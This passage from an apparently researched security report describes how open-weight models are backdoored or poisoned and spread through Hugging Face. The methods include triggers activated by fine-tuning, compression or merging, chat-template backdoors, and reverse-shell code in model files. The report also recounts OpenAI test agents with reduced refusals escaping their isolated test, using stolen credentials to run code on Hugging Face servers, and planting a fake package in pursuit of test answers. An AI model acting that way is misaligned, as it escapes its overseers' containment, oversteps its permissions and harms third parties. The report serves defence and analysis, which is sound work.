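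| Cost per useful answer | Low once the customer has paid for the server | Specialist staff and equipment, then running costs |
| Visibility | Developer may see none of the prompts | Customer may notice, but the developer might not |
| Withdrawal | Possible for the connected version, not remotely for the air-gapped one | Nobody can reliably recall the copy |
| Harm to other users | None from prompting alone | None unless an altered model goes back into use |

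The entries for extraction are the least certain, because no such case had become public by early December 2026. Neither TEE.fail nor Google's documentation shows how long a skilled attacker would need to get Gemini's weights out of a certified server. An independent test on a server that Google agreed to put at risk could provide an estimate. There is even less information about government sites.

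## Altered models passed on to unsuspecting users

Most people who run an open-weight model download it from a hub, a website for sharing models, and many get it from someone other than its developer. An adversary can offer these users an altered copy. The adversary needs no access to the developer, only the trust of the people who download the file. This adversary has to hide the change, unlike people who openly advertise models altered to remove refusals.

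### The path from developer to user

Hugging Face is the largest hub, with about 1.7 million models according to a count cited in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026). A developer's original model often passes through a chain of other people, who re-upload it, compress it, fine-tune it for particular jobs or merge it with other models. Each of them publishes a new file that users have to trust.

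An adversary might upload an altered copy under a name that resembles the developer's, or publish a useful-looking compressed or fine-tuned version. They could also share the small add-on matrices that LoRA produces. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites research showing that backdoored add-ons spread as people merge them into their own models and upload the results. An adversary could also take over a trusted publisher's account. Three accounts made about half the compressed copies in the 10a Labs study, so one stolen password could affect many files.

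Models that honest people build on an altered base model can inherit its planted behaviour. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its system prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned it to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted articles almost as accurately as a clean one (91.55 per cent against 91.68), so a company that tested only the sorting would not notice the backdoor.

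The company's own data may also be at risk. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows that the maker of an altered base model can recover examples that someone else later used to fine-tune it, if the maker can access the finished model. Longer fine-tuning made the recovered text match the originals more closely.

### Malicious files and malicious weights

Most reports of "poisoned models" concern malicious code packed into the model file, not altered weights. Some file formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. That code can steal passwords or take control of the computer, even if the weights are unaltered.

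*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested 77,974 models from Hugging Face and found 23 malicious ones, or about one in 3,400. All 23 did their harm through code. Some opened a "reverse shell", a connection that lets an attacker control the machine remotely.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four more real samples, including a reverse shell that Hugging Face removed within two days. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, which probably describes the same sample, reports that the file was 10.2 kilobytes, about 30,000 times too small for the model it was disguised as. Hugging Face's scanners missed the malicious code because it was inside an archive they could not read. PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository* reports that in May 2026 researchers found a fake OpenAI page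 spreading data-stealing malware on the site.

Safer formats store only numbers, so loading the file cannot run hidden code, but the weights in it can still have been altered. *Model-as-a-Trojan* points out that neither these formats nor the scanners check how the model behaves once it is running.

An adversary can also leave the weights alone and alter the chat template, text in the model file that arranges a conversation before the model processes it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how researchers uploaded several such models to Hugging Face and later removed them. It includes a completed security scan of one, which raised no warnings. Restoring the original template would remove this kind of backdoor.

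As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of secretly altered weights harming people who downloaded a model. The study of 77,974 models provides little evidence either way, because it covered only file types that can carry code and tested only for harmful actions by that code. A victim might see only a bad answer or a flaw in generated code and assume it was an ordinary mistake. Criminals may also have little use for the method, since malicious code can steal a password immediately, while an altered model does harm only when someone uses it in a way that triggers the altered behavior.

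Altering weights may not be difficult, despite the lack of cases. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed roughly 5,600 of the 2.8 billion weights in Microsoft's Phi-2. After five and a half minutes of training, the model produced a chosen word when a trigger was present. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next word matched the original model's at every position tested. The chosen word was harmless, and eight prompts are too few to show that the model was otherwise unchanged.

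### Fine-tuning that sets off planted behaviour

Something in the prompt usually triggers a backdoor. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) made models that behave well when downloaded but misbehave after the user fine-tunes them on harmless data. Their method, FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors), is close to TAR in reverse. It simulates an honest user's fine-tuning and trains the model to become harmful after that fine-tuning. The adversary doesn't need to know the user's data or do anything more after uploading the model.

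The team planted three behaviours in models with 1 to 3 billion weights: naming McDonald's in unrelated answers, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Acting as the user, they then fine-tuned each model for 2,000 steps on public datasets. The table shows how often a 3-billion-weight Llama model complied with harmful requests. It includes an ordinary Llama for comparison, because harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals in unaltered models.

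| User's training data | Ordinary model | FAB model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% |
| General instructions | 11% | 56% |
| Programming | 43% | 90% |
| Mathematics | 24% | 95% |
| Medical questions | 23% | 92% |

Before fine-tuning, a safety test would have rated the altered model slightly better than the genuine one. The advertising appeared less consistently. Phi-2 named the company in 0.3 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning, and in 44 to 65 per cent after training on programming, mathematics or medicine. After training on general instructions, which taught it to answer such questions normally, the figure was 0.6 per cent. Refusals of harmless requests never rose above about 25 per cent.

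Gloaguen and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that FAB is robust to the user's choices. In the smallest Llama model, the advertising appeared in 13 to 44 per cent of answers after full fine-tuning, depending on the data, but in only 0.2 to 9 per cent after LoRA. Since most people who adapt large models use LoRA, FAB might fail with many of them. The team ran this comparison only for advertising, so the loss of refusals may be more robust.

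FAB also made some models less capable. The 3-billion-weight model's score on a programming test fell from 57 to 43 per cent, a drop that a careful user could notice by comparing the model with the original. The method takes much more computing than ordinary fine-tuning, so the team did not try it on larger models. Still, the adversary can tolerate many failures, because a FAB model does harm even if the attack succeeds against only a small share of the people who download it.

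### Compression and merging

Earlier work by Egashira and colleagues showed that compression can have a similar effect. The full-size model passes its safety tests, but the planted behaviour appears when someone rounds the weights to make the file smaller. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) extended this to models that misbehave after any of 13 common changes, including several kinds of compression, removing less important weights or layers, and merging with another model.

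The experiments used four models and three planted behaviours, for 156 combinations in all. In 137 of them, the behaviour appeared in at least a fifth of the tests. As uploaded, an 8-billion-weight Llama model complied with 6 per cent of harmful requests. Merging it with a harmless model raised that rate to between 93 and 98 per cent. Compressing it to about four bits per weight raised the rate to between 11 and 96 per cent, depending on the method. The 11 per cent figure was for a format popular on home computers, but a smaller Qwen model reached 45 per cent in the same format.

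An honest publisher who repackages models could unknowingly pass on an altered one. The publisher could download the altered original, find nothing wrong with it, and compress it, which would activate the alteration, then distribute the result to thousands of users. Anyone who went back to test the original would also find nothing wrong.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

None of these methods involves breaking into the hub itself. In July 2026, intruders gained deep access to Hugging Face's systems, which raised the possibility that they had altered models already on the site.

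The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, and OpenAI had reduced their refusals to measure how well they could hack (OpenAI, 2026). The test was meant to be isolated from the internet, but the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and set out to get them.

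According to OpenAI's August technical report, on 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared the credentials with other agents. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets and then run the agents' commands. Over three days, they ran code on 41 servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July, they changed one private repository and proposed adding the change to the main code. Someone closed the proposal, and the change never reached a release.

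Hugging Face cut off the intruders that day without knowing who they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents.

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July, based on about 17,600 recovered actions. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and no other public models or datasets were affected. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that Hugging Face's published software matched its expected fingerprints.

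This is fairly good evidence that the models were untouched, especially since the agents wanted test answers and had no reason to alter a model. But it comes from the company that was attacked, and noze noted at the time that no independent forensic report had confirmed it. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code, but OpenAI describes a changed repository. Both could be true if the review covered only what remained after someone deleted the change.

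An attacker with the same access and a different aim could have used the 14 accounts to replace models that those users were able to edit. A malicious change to Hugging Face's own software might also have reached people who never downloaded an altered model, because many people use that software to load models from any source. It is unclear from published reports whether the agents could also have overwritten other people's model files. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents obtained write permissions and one store of 136 keys, but that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other attempts to reach keys and credentials.

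Users who had saved the hash, or fingerprint, of the genuine file could have noticed a replaced model by comparing the two files' hashes. A first-time user would probably have checked the download against a hash on the same website, and an intruder who controlled the site could have changed both the model and the hash.

The agents made a substitution of this kind inside OpenAI. They got Artifactory to store their own software under the name of a trusted package, so a later request for that package could have fetched theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any other task ran it. An altered model could be planted the same way in a company's internal store of downloaded models, where staff would see it under the usual name.

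### What hashes, signatures and tests can miss

A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. Tanveer points out that a hash supplied with a malicious model does not show whether the model behaves well. A digital signature also shows whose key was used to sign the file, so it can expose an altered re-upload of a signed original. It does not help if the adversary has stolen the key, or if they sign an altered model under their own name and people trust them.

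Compressed and fine-tuned versions are harder to check because even legitimate ones differ from the original. A provenance record can list the base model, who changed it and how. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends tracking the origins of both data and models. But a dishonest publisher can write a false record. The record is much more trustworthy if someone else can repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

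Behavioural tests examine what the user actually cares about, but only for the prompts and the version tested. Suppose a fine-tuned model advertises in 27.5 per cent of its answers, as one FAB model did after training on mathematics. The chance that ten ordinary questions all miss it is

0.725¹⁰ ≈ 4%

A quick test would therefore probably catch it, if the user runs the test after fine-tuning and asks about something other than mathematics. But a user might ask ten thousand questions without detecting a backdoor that has a secret trigger.

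Scanning the weights is not yet a reliable alternative. Tanveer's scanner correctly labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious.

Even a much better scanner could produce mostly false alarms on a large hub. If one in 3,400 of Hugging Face's 1.7 million models had altered weights, the rate found for malicious code, there would be 500 altered models. A scanner that caught 80 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean models would flag 400 altered models and about 17,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged model in 43 would be altered. The true rate is unknown and could be far lower, in which case an even smaller share of flagged models would be altered. Other hubs may offer less protection. Hugging Face was the only major hub with built-in scanners in September 2025, according to *On the (In)Security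 of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

Users are safest if they start from the developer's signed original, make any compressed version themselves and test the exact version they will run. Zhan and colleagues also recommend testing models in their final form. Gloaguen and colleagues found that FAB behaviour appears within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so users can look for it early. A bank could realistically take these precautions, but a hobbyist who downloads a ready-made file with one command will probably take none of them.

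### Passed-on models on the six measures

The table separates an adversary who has to attract users from one who takes over a source that people already trust.

| Measure | Upload under the adversary's own account | Trusted account or hub taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Depends on who downloads the model and what they do with it | More downloads, but the planted behaviour may still fail |
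| Capability reached | Open models | Open models, including the most popular |
| Cost of a working attack | Little computing for a small model, but time to win users | A break-in or stolen credentials as well |
| Visibility | Anyone can inspect the file, but few would recognise the change | Break-in may leave traces, and saved hashes can expose the change |
| Withdrawal | Hub can remove the page but not downloaded copies | The same, though the publisher can restore the original |
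| Harm to other users | People who download the model or use one built on it | The same, but potentially far more people |

An amateur with the budget RAND assigns to OC1 attackers could afford to alter a small model and upload it. Persuading people to choose it over the developer's version is harder, which makes a trusted account valuable to an attacker. Cleanup would be slow because people who had merged the altered model into their own would have to find out that they had used it, and then rebuild their models from a clean copy.
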